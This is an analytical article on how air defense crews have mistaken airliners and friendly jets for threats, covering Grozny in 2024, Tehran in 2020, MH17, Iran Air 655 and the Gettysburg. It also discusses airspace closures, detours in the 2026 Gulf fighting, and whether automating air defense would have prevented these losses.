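| 08:13:27 | He fires the first missile | Leak |
| 08:13:31 | First bang | Cockpit voice recorder |
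| 08:13:48 | He fires the second missile | Leak |
| 08:13:56 | Second bang | Cockpit voice recorder |
| 08:15 | Airspace closure around Grozny begins, apparently | Controllers' calls |
| 08:21:42 | A coordinator tells Grozny's controllers about the closure | Controllers' calls |

The launch times and the gap in radar tracking come from a later batch of Minval's material, summarized in Caucasian Knot's *Azerbaijani journalists publish names of those involved in AZAL plane crash*. That batch puts the closure at 08:12 instead of 08:15. By the time given in the Kazakh transcript, the closure began a minute and a half after the first explosion. Even a closure at 08:12 would have been too late to get the airliner out of the area.

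The note also gives the target's measurements, which United24 Media's *Azerbaijani media names Russian commander linked to passenger plane crash* quoted: 7,000 meters away at an angle of 338 degrees, 490 meters high, flying at 118 meters a second on a heading of 230 degrees. The airliner was flying at almost the same speed just before the first bang, 225 knots or 116 meters a second, but its height and heading were different, at 1,067 meters above sea level and 325 degrees.

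But it was climbing at 19.3 meters a second and banking to the right, which at that speed turns an aircraft by about 2.4 degrees a second. If both rates had been steady, the figures half a minute earlier would have been:

Height: 1,067 − 30 × 19.3 ≈ 490 meters

Heading: 325 − 30 × 2.4 = 253 degrees

This is close enough that the target in the note could well be the airliner. The note could still be a forgery, because Kazakhstan had published the flight data five months before the note appeared, and a forger could have done the same arithmetic. The launch times also need correction. A missile would have to average 1,750 meters a second to cover 7 kilometers in four seconds, faster than a Pantsir's missile can fly, so the clocks probably disagree by a few seconds.

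If the measurements are right, there were two reasons for doubt. First, the target's speed of 118 meters a second, or 425 kilometers an hour, was more than twice that of a typical propeller-driven attack drone. Second, the target was not flying toward the launcher. If 338 degrees was its direction from the launcher, a direct approach would have been on a heading of 158 degrees, and its heading of 230 was 72 degrees off that. On a straight path it would have passed about 7 × sin 72° ≈ 6.7 kilometers away. It might still have been heading for something the launcher was guarding, but the crew had no particular reason to fear for itself.

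The Pantsir captain wrote that dense fog kept him from seeing the target through his optics and that he had reported this. He had about 90 to 150 seconds between detecting the target and firing. He reached his superiors, and the leaked material says a general ordered him to fire. PS752's operator, by contrast, fired without permission after failing, Iran says, to reach his superiors.

Asking headquarters helps only if headquarters knows more than the crew. According to the leak, the division's radars tracked the airliner steadily until 08:09, lost it as it came in to land, and picked it up again only after 08:13. If so, the general heard about an unknown low-flying target during the few minutes when a known airliner was missing from his radar picture, and he may have thought they were two different aircraft. Grozny's controllers were talking to the plane throughout, but it isn't known whether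 anyone in the air defense division called them.

### A malfunction or a mistake?

Three days after the crash, Russian President Vladimir Putin apologized to Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, for a "tragic incident" in Russian airspace, but did not say that Russia had shot the plane down. In October 2025 he told Aliyev that Russian missiles were responsible. He blamed the presence of a Ukrainian drone and technical malfunctions in the air defense system, and said the missiles had exploded several meters from the plane.

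Air defense missiles normally explode close to a target and damage it with fragments, as the one that destroyed MH17 did, so a nearby explosion is not a sign that the missile malfunctioned.

Putin did not explain publicly what had malfunctioned. A missile aimed at a drone might have hit the airliner instead, which would make this a guidance failure like the loss of Siberia Airlines 1812. The leaked measurements count against that, because they appear to describe the airliner itself. A faulty radar might have made the plane look like a drone, but the speed and height in the note seem accurate. The IFF set or the communications might have failed, and a communications failure would fit the captain's complaint about having only a mobile phone. In either of those last two cases, people decided to fire without information that working equipment would have given them.

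On April 15, 2026, the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries announced that they had agreed on compensation and attributed the crash to an unintentional air defense strike, wording that fits either explanation. Radio Azattyq's *Лавров* reported that in July Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the two countries had settled all questions about the crash. Aliyev had announced a year earlier that Azerbaijan would take Russia to an international court, where judges might have asked for the launcher's records. The settlement makes it less likely that the public will see those records.

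It therefore remains unknown whether the launcher queried the airliner's transponder, what reply it got, and whether a drone was close enough to be confused with the plane. The evidence somewhat favors misidentification by operators with poor equipment, but it depends heavily on a leak.

### What drones change

In the older cases, crews could in principle have used speed and altitude to tell an airliner from an attacker. Drones make these measurements less useful near an airport. A long-range propeller drone flies at perhaps 150 to 200 kilometers an hour and often stays low. An airliner about to land is also low and has slowed to around 250 kilometers an hour.

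Small drones are also hard to detect. The strength of a radar echo is proportional to the target's reflecting area and falls with the fourth power of distance, so detection range grows only with the fourth root of that area:

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

If an airliner reflects 1,000 times as much energy as a small drone, the same radar can detect the airliner about 5.6 times farther away, for example at 200 kilometers instead of 36. To catch drones, a crew has to watch weak, slow and low tracks that it might once have filtered out, including those of birds, light aircraft and airliners that hills have hidden until the last few minutes.

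GPS jamming makes airliners harder to identify. Most airliners broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, which gets that position from satellite navigation. When flight 8243 lost GPS, its broadcasts disappeared from public tracking sites. An aircraft can still answer a radar's query during GPS jamming, because its transponder replies do not depend on GPS in the same way. Defenders who rely on ADS-B therefore lose track of civil traffic when jamming starts, but those with a civil radar feed may still see it.

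The jamming also kept the airliner in danger longer. Without GPS, the pilots had to fly an approach that depended on a beacon and a controller's instructions, and they abandoned their first attempt 20 minutes before the missile exploded. Low cloud might have prevented a landing anyway, but with GPS they would have been more likely to land before then.

A drone raid can also last for hours, and raids can recur for months. Each hour that an airport stays open under an alert, more harmless flights pass crews who expect an attack. Even if the chance of mistaking any one flight for a threat stays tiny, the total risk grows with the number of flights. Fatigue and repeated real attacks could also raise the chance of a mistake on each flight.

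Drones should in one respect make crews more patient, because a single drone usually carries a small warhead and letting one through tends to do limited harm. A commander who thinks that destroying an airliner is 20 times worse than letting one drone through should fire only if the probability that the target is a drone is above 20/21, or about 95 percent. Crews often have time to gather that much evidence, since a drone flying at 50 meters a second takes 140 seconds to cover 7 kilometers. They have less time when a raid mixes drones with much faster missiles, which is part of the case for faster automatic defenses.

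### The Gettysburg and its own aircraft

On December 22, 2024, three days before the Grozny shootdown, the crew of the US cruiser *Gettysburg* made a similar mistake despite having far more information. They shot down an American F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. The *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser like the *Vincennes*, was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships with drones and missiles.

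The Navy published its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody challenged a mistaken decision firmly enough. News accounts that quote the investigation itself add that the crew lacked several kinds of information and didn't know it.

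The carrier had launched its first strikes on Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. As the last jets returned, observers on the cruiser *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The two Super Hornets were labeled "unknown", and the cruiser then misidentified the first as an anti-ship cruise missile.

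The systems that should have corrected this were unreliable. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on the main problems:

- The IFF equipment sometimes showed old data, failed to display encrypted Mode 5 replies, or did not match replies to the right tracks.
- Link 16, the data network through which aircraft and ships share their positions, had been failing for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening.
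- The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

Any crew might lose one of these systems, but the greater danger was that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was faulty, so they would have read a missing reply as evidence of an enemy. Suppose, hypothetically, that the odds that an unknown track is a missile are 1 to 10, and that a missile never replies. If working IFF gets a reply from 95 percent of friendly aircraft, silence is 1 / 0.05 = 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friend, and the odds become 20 to 10, a probability of 67 percent. If the equipment in fact shows replies from only half of friendly aircraft, the screen looks the same, but silence is only twice as likely from a missile, and the odds become 2 to 10, a probability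 of 17 percent.

A crew that believed all friendly aircraft had landed would also have been more likely to assume from the start that a contact was hostile, and would have had little reason to check whether it was friendly.

The pilots could see the missile coming. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." An officer on the strike group's watch took almost five minutes to order a hold or cease-fire. The second missile, launched only about a minute after the first, passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Only an almost immediate order could have prevented that launch. The delay could have mattered more for a third Super Hornet, which the *Gettysburg* also targeted but did not fire on.

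#### Who was at fault?

The investigators held the captain of the *Gettysburg* responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reported that they found his decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had. The Navy relieved him in January 2025. Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* received a milder verdict, although his ship killed 290 people and the *Gettysburg* killed nobody. His superiors thought he had acted properly on what his crew told him.

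In 1988 the Navy judged the captain mostly on what he believed at the time, while the 2024 investigators also considered what the captain in that case could have found out. They concluded that he could have understood and compensated for both the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared watch. The 2024 standard gives captains a better incentive to check their equipment before a fight, but it is less useful in the last minute, when a captain can hardly diagnose an IFF fault.

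The investigation rightly did not blame him alone. The ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk. A senior officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem involved Aegis software and was "not just a cruiser issue", since other ships had it too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

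The software fault fits Jeffrey Ding's argument that the way the Pentagon buys and maintains software creates hazards for crews. But neither of the two detailed news accounts establishes whether a sailor or the software first labeled the jet a cruise missile. The case is therefore good evidence that a modern Aegis crew can be badly misinformed about its own side's aircraft, but we can infer little from it about what a more automated ship would have done.

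In the 1988 shootdown, the *Vincennes* crew had correct data on its displays but misread or overlooked it. Better displays might not have helped the *Gettysburg* crew much, because part of its data was missing or out of date. That crew needed a clear warning that its IFF could not be trusted.

### Borris, Kuwait and Hormuz

In September 2025, after a series of drone sightings in Denmark, soldiers at theBorris military training area in the west of the country fired 43 shots at what may have been a passenger plane. If so, expecting drones was apparently enough to cause the mistake, even in peacetime.

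An observer on the ground can easily mistake a distant airliner for a nearby drone, because the eye measures angles, not distance. An airliner 10 kilometers away, crossing the view at 230 meters a second, moves through 0.023 radians, or 1.3 degrees, each second. A drone 500 meters away has the same angular speed at 11.5 meters a second. At night, when only their lights are visible, the two can look identical. A radar that measures range would distinguish them immediately, so the incident is better evidence about soldiers firing by eye than about missile crews.

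Two losses of American fighters in 2026 are even less relevant, because reports attributed both to mistakes by the crews of other aircraft, not by crews on the ground. Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March, and an F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. The Hormuz reports are only a day old and could change.

A fighter pilot relies on some of the same aids as a missile crew, including IFF and data links, and can just as easily mistake another aircraft for the enemy he expects. But he can often turn away or fly closer for a better look, which a launcher crew cannot do. These losses are therefore weak evidence about how launcher crews classify tracks or how much a ground system should automate. They do show that encrypted IFF does not reliably protect even the aircraft that carry it, and airliners don't carry it.

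## Keeping airliners away from missile crews, 1988 to 2026

Governments can protect airliners from missile crews by closing the airspace around their missile units, or by leaving it open and telling the crews exactly where each civil flight is. Neither measure depends on a calm crew or a sophisticated radar. The airliners lost in 1988, 2014, 2020 and 2024 were all flying through open airspace, and air traffic controllers knew they were there.

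### Warnings in the Gulf

After the attack on the *Stark* in 1987, the United States issued a notice to airmen (NOTAM) for the Persian Gulf. Pilots were to listen on the distress channels and identify themselves if a US warship called, and aircraft that did not answer might be at risk. The United States could not close the airspace, because its ships were in international waters where Iran and its neighbors ran air traffic control. The notice did not include the ships' positions, so an airliner could comply with it and still fly directly over a cruiser.

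Airlines had practical reasons to keep flying. No route from Bandar Abbas to Dubai avoids the Gulf. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed it each week, so some 40,000 must have crossed between the notice and the loss of Iran Air 655. No US ship had hit any of them, so the danger would have looked remote.

ICAO's investigators recommended that warships carry radios for monitoring civil air traffic control, that military forces learn the local air routes and schedules, and that ships use standard wording pilots would understand when challenging aircraft. These were sensible responses to what went wrong on the *Vincennes*, whose only VHF radio stayed on the distress channel. ICAO then developed Document 9554, a manual on military activities that endanger civil aircraft. Such guidance depends on the forces operating the missiles being willing to talk to air traffic controllers.

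### Why Ukraine closed only the lower airspace

On July 14, 2014, three days before MH17 was shot down, Ukraine raised the upper limit of its restricted airspace to 32,000 feet. MH17 flew 1,000 feet above that. According to extracts on Code7700, a website for pilots, the Dutch Safety Board could not establish exactly why Ukraine chose this height, and found that the authorities had not considered completely closing the airspace over the east.

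The 32,000-foot limit does not match the reach of any of the larger missiles in the area, according to Code7700, which lists 36,000 feet for the older SA-6 and 72,000 for the Buk. A height limit protects the airliners above it only if nothing on the ground can shoot that high, so protecting them from a Buk would have required closing every altitude that airliners use.

According to The World's *Malaysia Airlines flight 17* (2015), the Board concluded that Ukraine had "sufficient reason" to close the airspace fully but that "nobody gave a thought" to the threat to airliners. Dai Whittingham, a former Royal Air Force officer who headed Britain's Flight Safety Committee, objected that this was hindsight. He has a point, since Malaysia Airlines and 60 other carriers were still using the route. But many airlines had already decided to avoid eastern Ukraine because of the attacks on military aircraft,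 so the danger was foreseeable.

A later inquiry seemed to contradict the Board. In 2019, the Dutch parliament asked for another look at the closure decision, which led to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Factual inquiry into the airspace closure above and around eastern Ukraine* (2021). According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s ambassador on MH17 case*, the Foundation did not find enough facts to show that the officials responsible for restricting airspace knew of a threat to civil aviation. The Dutch government therefore maintained that there was no convincing legal evidence against Ukraine.

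The two findings are compatible, since there may have been good reason to close the airspace even if the officials who could have closed it never recognized that reason. The Foundation's finding matters more for legal blame and the Board's for prevention, because such officials will keep missing threats unless someone tells them which weapons are being fired at military aircraft and how high those weapons can reach.

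Money is another possible motive, because a country that closes its airspace loses the fees airlines pay to cross it. At a hypothetical fee of $500 a flight, the roughly 900 flights over the Donetsk region in the week before the shootdown would have earned Ukraine about $450,000. But if nobody considered a full closure, nobody decided to keep the airspace open for the fees.

### Tehran's open airspace

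Iran says its military assessed the risk of misidentifying airliners in January 2020. According to the Government of Canada's forensic report, the military rated that risk "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border, "high" on four airways in western Iran, and "low" for flights leaving Tehran's main airport. Iran said the risk was very high near the border because aircraft there could not get out of the way in time if the Americans struck back.

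The Canadian team found this unconvincing. Controllers kept using the four western airways until about 05:15, three hours after Iran's missile attack. Nobody could predict when or where a counterstrike would come, so aircraft near Tehran might have had just as little time. Iran also said it would have stopped departures "in the event of a conflict", although it had just attacked bases used by US forces. ICAO's guidance defines a conflict zone more broadly, to include airspace where opposing forces are on heightened alert.

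A "low" risk for each flight can still justify a closure. Between the missile attack at about 02:00 and PS752's takeoff at 06:12, 15 airliners landed at the airport and 9 took off, counting PS752. Suppose, hypothetically, that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being shot down:

Chance of losing at least one: 1 − 0.999^24 ≈ 2.4%

With 170 people on each aircraft, that comes to about four expected deaths, compared with a few hours of delays and diversions for 24 flights.

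Official warnings did not prevent PS752 from taking off from Tehran. At 03:40 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned American airlines from Tehran's airspace, citing the danger of misidentification. But none of the airlines using the airport that morning was American, and Ukraine was not on the FAA's distribution list. The FAA announced the ban on Twitter at 05:22, 50 minutes before PS752 took off. Iran issued its first notice at 09:19, about three hours after the crash, and it covered only traffic to and from Iraq.

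Iran faulted the airline for not following the news on social media, where an Iranian agency had reported the missile attack by 02:27. An airline could have inferred from that report that flying was risky, but only Iran's military knew that it had put missile launchers beside the airport. No other airline had restricted its departures that morning either.

Officials and outsiders have offered several reasons for keeping the airspace open:

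| Explanation | Who offered it | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A closure would have tipped off the United States about the missile attack | Hassan Rezaeifar, who led Iran's investigation, in a recorded call | Iran had warned Iraqi officials hours earlier, expecting them to tell the Americans |
| Iran had long experience of managing its airspace safely in wartime | Iran, in public statements | The Iran-Iraq war, which Iran cited, included the loss of Iran Air 655, though to an American ship |
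| The decision was technical and political | Foreign Minister Javad Zarif | He did not give the actual reasons |
| Officials in Tehran ignored a military request to close it | General Hajizadeh | The Canadian team found nothing to support this |
| A closure would have led Iranians to move money abroad | Media and victims' families | The Canadian team could not tell whether it mattered |
| Airliners would deter an American counterattack | Media and victims' families | The Canadian team found nothing to confirm this |

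The fear of tipping off the Americans is the most specific of these explanations. Steven Zaloga, a missile analyst, suggested a similar motive within days of the crash, in an article carried by the trade journal AJOT. That fear could explain why the airspace was open before 02:00, but not why it stayed open for the next four hours, when the attack was no longer a secret.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Iran has two parallel militaries, the regular forces and the IRGC, each with its own air defenses, and a civil authority normally issues notices to pilots. The Canadian team thought the Supreme Council for National Security, which brings together civilian and military leaders, very likely had final authority.

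### Governments as judges of their own airspace

Under the Chicago Convention, each country is responsible for the safety of civil flights in its airspace. No international rule specifies when it must close that airspace. The government judging the danger may therefore be fighting in the conflict itself, or may want to hide an operation or avoid admitting that it has lost control of territory.

Canada responded to PS752 with the Safer Skies initiative, which aims to give governments common practices for sharing information and issuing warnings, and to improve how airlines assess risk. Canada also funded a permanent office to monitor conflict zones and alert airlines. These measures should make airlines less likely to fly into danger unknowingly, but they don't require a government at war to close its airspace.

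Other governments can forbid or discourage their own airlines from flying over a conflict zone. The FAA issued such warnings more readily after MH17. The Dutch Safety Board's *Safe flight routes*, a study prompted by MH17 and PS752, concluded that flight bans over conflict zones need to be imposed sooner. Foreign governments have less reason to play down the danger, but they also know less about it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first rated the risk to flights over Iran below 25,000 feet as high two days after PS752 was shot down. No outside regulator could have known before the crash that a launcher had arrived near the airport at midnight.

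Ukraine acted much faster in 2022, closing its airspace to civil flights on the day the full-scale Russian invasion began. The Flight Safety Foundation had urged both Ukraine and Russia beforehand to be ready to close their airspace quickly. Ukrainian and Russian crews have since fired huge numbers of missiles over Ukraine, but no scheduled airliners have been flying there. Russia closed some airports in the south but kept most of its airspace open. A Russian missile hit Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 while it was flying to one of the airports still in use.

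### Telling the crew where the airliners are

Where airspace stays open, missile crews need to know which radar tracks are civil aircraft. Air traffic controllers get a flight's identity and route from its flight plan, and its position from radar and its transponder. A liaison office can pass this information to an air defense headquarters, which sends it to the crews by data link or voice. If a civil flight's reported position matches a track on a crew's radar, the crew can label the track as an airliner.

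Iran says it had a military-run coordination center inside Tehran's civil control center that was supposed to pass flight data through the air defense command to units in the field. PS752's pilots asked to start their engines at 05:51. Controllers requested military clearance a minute later, and the request had reached the coordination center by 05:54. The approval came back at 05:55.

The approval took four minutes, but there is no public evidence that the launcher's crew heard of it. Military approval of a takeoff does little to protect the flight if the crews under its path aren't told.

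The data can mislead a crew even when it arrives. Suppose PS752 was 15 kilometers from the launcher and its civil position had appeared correctly on the crew's display. Because the radar picture was rotated by 105 degrees, the radar track would have appeared somewhere else:

Distance between the two: 2 × 15 × sin(52.5°) ≈ 24 kilometers

The crew would have seen an airliner with no radar track and, 24 kilometers away, a track that matched no civil flight. An alert crew might have realized that its radar was misaligned, but a crew expecting a cruise missile might have become even surer that it had found one.

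Timetables are much less reliable than live positions for identifying airliners, because flights can leave late. PS752 took off 57 minutes after its scheduled departure, and Iran Air 655 took off 27 minutes after the departure time the *Vincennes* crew had. Live positions can also fail to reach air defense crews because of GPS jamming, as near Grozny, or an overloaded military network, as may have happened near Tehran.

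The problems caused by secrecy and sudden launcher moves are harder to fix with equipment. Armies hide their launchers from the enemy, so civil controllers often don't know which flights are passing over them. A launcher that moves at night also has to reconnect with its headquarters before it can receive any information.

Ukrainian controllers could not have sent flight data to the launcher that shot down MH17, which had secretly crossed the border that night for use against Ukraine. Closing the airspace would still have protected the airliner, because it did not require the launcher crew's cooperation.

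### The 2026 war and the cost of detours

Fighting between the United States and Iran in 2026 closed or restricted much of the Middle East's airspace. In July EASA warned European airlines against flying over the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and other parts of the Gulf (Gokulan 2026, *Flying via the UAE?*). It extended the warning to August 31 (Gokulan, *Flying through the Gulf?*) and then, after more fighting, to September 30 (airliners.de, *EASA verlängert Luftraumwarnung für Golfregion bis Ende September*). It also narrowed the Gulf warning while still advising airlines to stay out of Iran, Iraq and Lebanon altogether (The Jerusalem Post, *EU aviation safety agency narrows Gulf airspace warning*).

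The best figures on the extra flying caused by detours come from the airlines' trade association, IATA. Careen reports in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* that flights in or through the region flew a net 73.3 million extra kilometers and 68,605 extra hours between March and October 2026, or about 280 extra hours a day. Some journeys between New Delhi and Copenhagen took almost three hours longer in March 2026 than in February 2025. IATA represents the companies that pay for the detours, so it has an interest in showing that they are expensive, but the figures are plausible because so many long routes cross the region.

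Closures also push traffic into airspace that remains open. Saudi Arabia had 33,073 overflights in August 2026, up from 15,395 a year earlier, and Syria had 17,293, up from 4,709. Some of the rerouted flights were near missile crews again by September 30, when EASA advised airlines to avoid part of Saudi airspace too. Houthi attacks deep inside the country had raised the risk of misidentification, interceptions and falling debris (Xinhua's *EASA warns airlines to avoid parts of Saudi airspace amid regional escalation* (2026)).

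A closure can also increase the danger to any aircraft still in the closed airspace. Suppose a crew normally sees 300 tracks a day, of which 3, or 1 percent, are attackers. If a closure removes 290 of the harmless tracks, 3 of the remaining 10, or 30 percent, are attackers. The crew would be right to be more suspicious, but an evacuation flight or a lost airliner would face much more risk than before. So would an airliner still on its way out when the crew hears that the sky is empty. The *Gettysburg* crew similarly mistakenly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

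No one has measured how many shootdowns airspace closures have prevented, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since nobody knows which flights a crew would have fired on. The case for closures rests mostly on the simple logic that they keep airliners away from missile crews, as a closure would have done in 2014 and 2020.

### The dispute over Russian airspace

On September 1, 2026, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky warned airlines and insurers that Ukraine's drones would make Russian airspace "completely unsafe" for the rest of the war. Russian President Vladimir Putin called this "state terrorism" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Zelensky warns airlines Russian skies not safe*). Days earlier, Zelensky had ordered 1,000 drone attacks a day (Meduza, *‘Drone-infested skies are no place for civilian aviation’*, 2026). Zelensky said Ukraine posed no threat to civil aviation, "but there will be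 drones in Russia's skies" (CNA, *Zelenskyy warns airlines Russian skies not safe due to Ukraine drones*, 2026).

Russia promised to prevent any disruption to civil flights, according to Al-Monitor's *Moscow vows to avoid airspace disruption despite Zelenskiy's aviation warning* (2026). Ukraine would gain if foreign airlines stopped flying to Moscow, and Russia wanted to show that life there was normal. Zelenskiy's warning could still be right, because the loss of flight 8243 had already shown that Russian missile crews watching for Ukrainian drones could endanger an airliner even if no drone came near it.

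Most Western airlines were already avoiding Russia, so the warning mattered mainly to Chinese, Turkish and Middle Eastern carriers. Corry (2026), in *Ukrainian president warns of Russian airspace dangers for airlines*, noted that insurers might withdraw cover and force the carriers to suspend routes. Insurers could be a useful check on governments because they pay if an airliner is lost and earn nothing from overflight fees. But they can also be overcautious, and they depend on the same incomplete information as everyone else outside the military.

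ICAO responded the next day by calling on governments to protect civil aircraft. It argued that rerouting flights "does not address the fundamental security threat", and pointed to the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against such aircraft (ATC News' *ICAO statement on the safety and security of international civil aviation* (2026)). The ban may deter a government from attacking airliners on purpose, but it does much less to restrain a crew that thinks it is firing at a drone. A longer route protects passengers better against that mistake. ICAO also said it was revising its guidance on flights over and near conflict zones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *ICAO revises conflict zone aviation safety guidance following Ukraine’s warning* (2026).

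## Would automation have prevented these shootdowns?

When airspace stays open, an airliner's safety depends on the people and software that identify its track. Automation could mean software that checks the equipment for faults, matches tracks to civil flights, advises the crew, launches a missile without an order, or blocks a launch. Much of the international debate has been about launching without an order, which would probably have helped these airliners least.

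### The case for machines

Larry Lewis argued in detail for automation in a 2018 paper from CNA, a US military research organization. He has also served on the US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to his CNA staff profile, *Larry Lewis*. Many participants in those talks wanted a guarantee that a person would make the final decision to fire, but Lewis replied that people often make that decision badly.

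His evidence comes mostly from ground wars. In Afghanistan, misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces. In May 2011, soldiers at a mountain outpost in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one of them apparently carrying a weapon. The outpost had been attacked every day for a week, and the commander approved an attack in self-defense. The people on the ridge were girls using sickles to cut grass for their animals. One died and four were wounded.

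The soldiers in Kunar, like the crew of the *Vincennes*, expected an attack and mistook an ambiguous sight for the start of one. Software has no fear and doesn't get tired. Roboticists have argued that it could also avoid scenario fulfillment, using Iran Air 655 as their example. They are clearly right about the altitude. The airliner climbed about 11,500 feet in the seven minutes before the firing order, so a program that subtracted each altitude from the next would not have reported a descent.

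Some tasks are better left entirely to the machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably. She argues that merely putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security".

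Lewis also considers air defense one of the easier settings for autonomous weapons, because civilians there are rare or easy to recognize. Civilians were neither rare nor easy to recognize near Bandar Abbas, Tehran and Grozny. Air defense may still be an easier setting than ground combat, since an airliner has a flight plan and a transponder, while an Afghan farmer has no equivalent.

The casualty figures show that people make mistakes, but not that a machine looking at the same scene would make fewer. Better equipment can even make people careless. Lewis reports that in Afghanistan drones, despite their excellent cameras and precise weapons, caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. Commanders had trusted the drones so much that they accepted weak procedures for choosing targets.

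For that reason, his main proposal is that forces do more of the work before anyone is under pressure, rather than remove the person. In Afghanistan, planners learned to establish what normal civilian life looked like in an area before an operation began. An air defense crew could similarly learn the day's flights before the first one took off.

Connecting reports from different sensors might have prevented the loss of Lieutenant White's F/A-18 in 2003. According to CNA, an early warning plane had reported his aircraft as friendly before anyone fired, but the Patriot system had not connected that report with its own track. If the missile on the Patriot's display was a ghost, or false track, as Hawley believes, connecting them might not have been enough. Otherwise, the report could have saved him.

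### The case against

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts studied 28 air defense systems, the Patriot losses, and the shootdowns of Iran Air 655, MH17 and PS752. They concluded that decades of automation had left operators with a job that was both minimal and impossibly complex.

Like Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the Patriot losses, they argue that operators who mostly watch the system lose the practice and attention needed to catch a rare mistake. They add that operators often don't understand how the software reaches its decisions, so they have little basis for overruling it. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado in 2003 was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

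Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defense system uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley says the military can satisfy the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

Bode and Watts also doubt that better target definitions can solve the problem. A broad definition of a missile can include friendly aircraft, as it did the Tornado. If engineers narrow it, the system may ignore a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes from an unusual angle. Software, like a crew, has to trade false alarms against misses, but engineers make that choice long before the battle.

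Patriot and Aegis follow rules an engineer can trace, while modern AI learns from examples and can fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions, according to a 2026 paper by ARI, a US policy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI. The Pentagon's Maven system learned to recognize objects largely from images of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it worked poorly when analysts first used it over Ukraine. A classifier trained on ordinary airline traffic might similarly fail on a flight like Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, which had lost GPS, abandoned two landings and was turning at low altitude.

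There is strong evidence that Patriot crews became worse at supervising their automated system, but little evidence that this happened in the airliner shootdowns. People, not software, labeled Iran Air 655 an F-14. Bode and Watts, who warn about this decline in supervision, think the launcher that hit PS752 was probably in manual mode, because an airliner would be unlikely to fit a computer's definition of a cruise missile. Nobody has shown that a wrong computer label led any of these crews to fire on an airliner. The warning is more relevant to automation as a possible remedy, because giving crews who now decide for themselves an automated launcher to supervise could create the same problem that Patriot crews had.

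An automated system would depend on the same sensors as the crew it replaced, so a misaligned radar would give it the same false direction. It could also repeat the crew's assumptions, because the order that classified every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy" would be easy to write into software. A machine would be faster and could run a hundred checks in the time an operator needs to read one number, but it couldn't check a track against flight data it never received.

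Both sides want operators to be better informed. Lewis wants crews to have more information before they have to decide, and Bode and Watts want operators to have sources beyond the system's own output. The two sides disagree mainly about whether international law should require human control of each attack.

### Five kinds of automation, four airliners

The table covers the five changes separately. An equipment check looks for faults such as a misaligned radar. Matching compares each track with live civil flight data. An advisory classifier estimates what a track is and leaves the decision to the crew. Under automatic launch, the system fires unless a person intervenes. A hold-fire check can block or delay a launch but cannot start one.

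The answers are judgments, and each depends on the assumption next to it.

| | Iran Air 655 | MH17 | PS752 | Flight 8243 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment check | Possibly saved. Assumes a warning that the transponder box was still set to the airport's distance, and a crew that then drops the F-14 report. | Probably lost anyway. Assumes the launcher worked as designed, so there was no fault to find. | Probably saved. Assumes the radar really was misaligned, and that the operator would recognize a departing airliner on a correct display. | Cannot be known. Russia has not said what malfunctioned. |
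| Matching to civil flights | Probably saved. Assumes Iran would send live flight data to US warships, which was very unlikely. | Probably lost anyway. Assumes no link to Ukrainian controllers. A receiver for airliners' position broadcasts might have helped. | Probably saved. Assumes a working data link and an aligned radar. | Possibly saved. Assumes controllers could supply a position. Eleven minutes earlier, one could not see the plane on his display. |
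| Advisory classifier | Possibly saved. Assumes it gives weight to the climb, and that the crew believes it over the F-14 report. | Cannot be known. Assumes it has only height and speed, which also fit a large military transport. | Possibly saved. Assumes it uses speed and climb, and that the operator heeds it within 43 seconds. | Possibly saved. Assumes the leaked speed is right, and that the software rules out slow propeller drones. |
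| Automatic launch | Depends on the rule. Saved if the software requires a missile's speed, lost if it acts on the label "assumed enemy". | Probably lost anyway. Assumes the software fires on any track in range that does not answer as a friend. | Cannot be known. Lost if the software fires on everything that does not answer as a friend, saved if it requires a missile's flight profile. | Cannot be known. Lost if any low, unidentified track counts as a drone, saved if the software excludes tracks this fast. |
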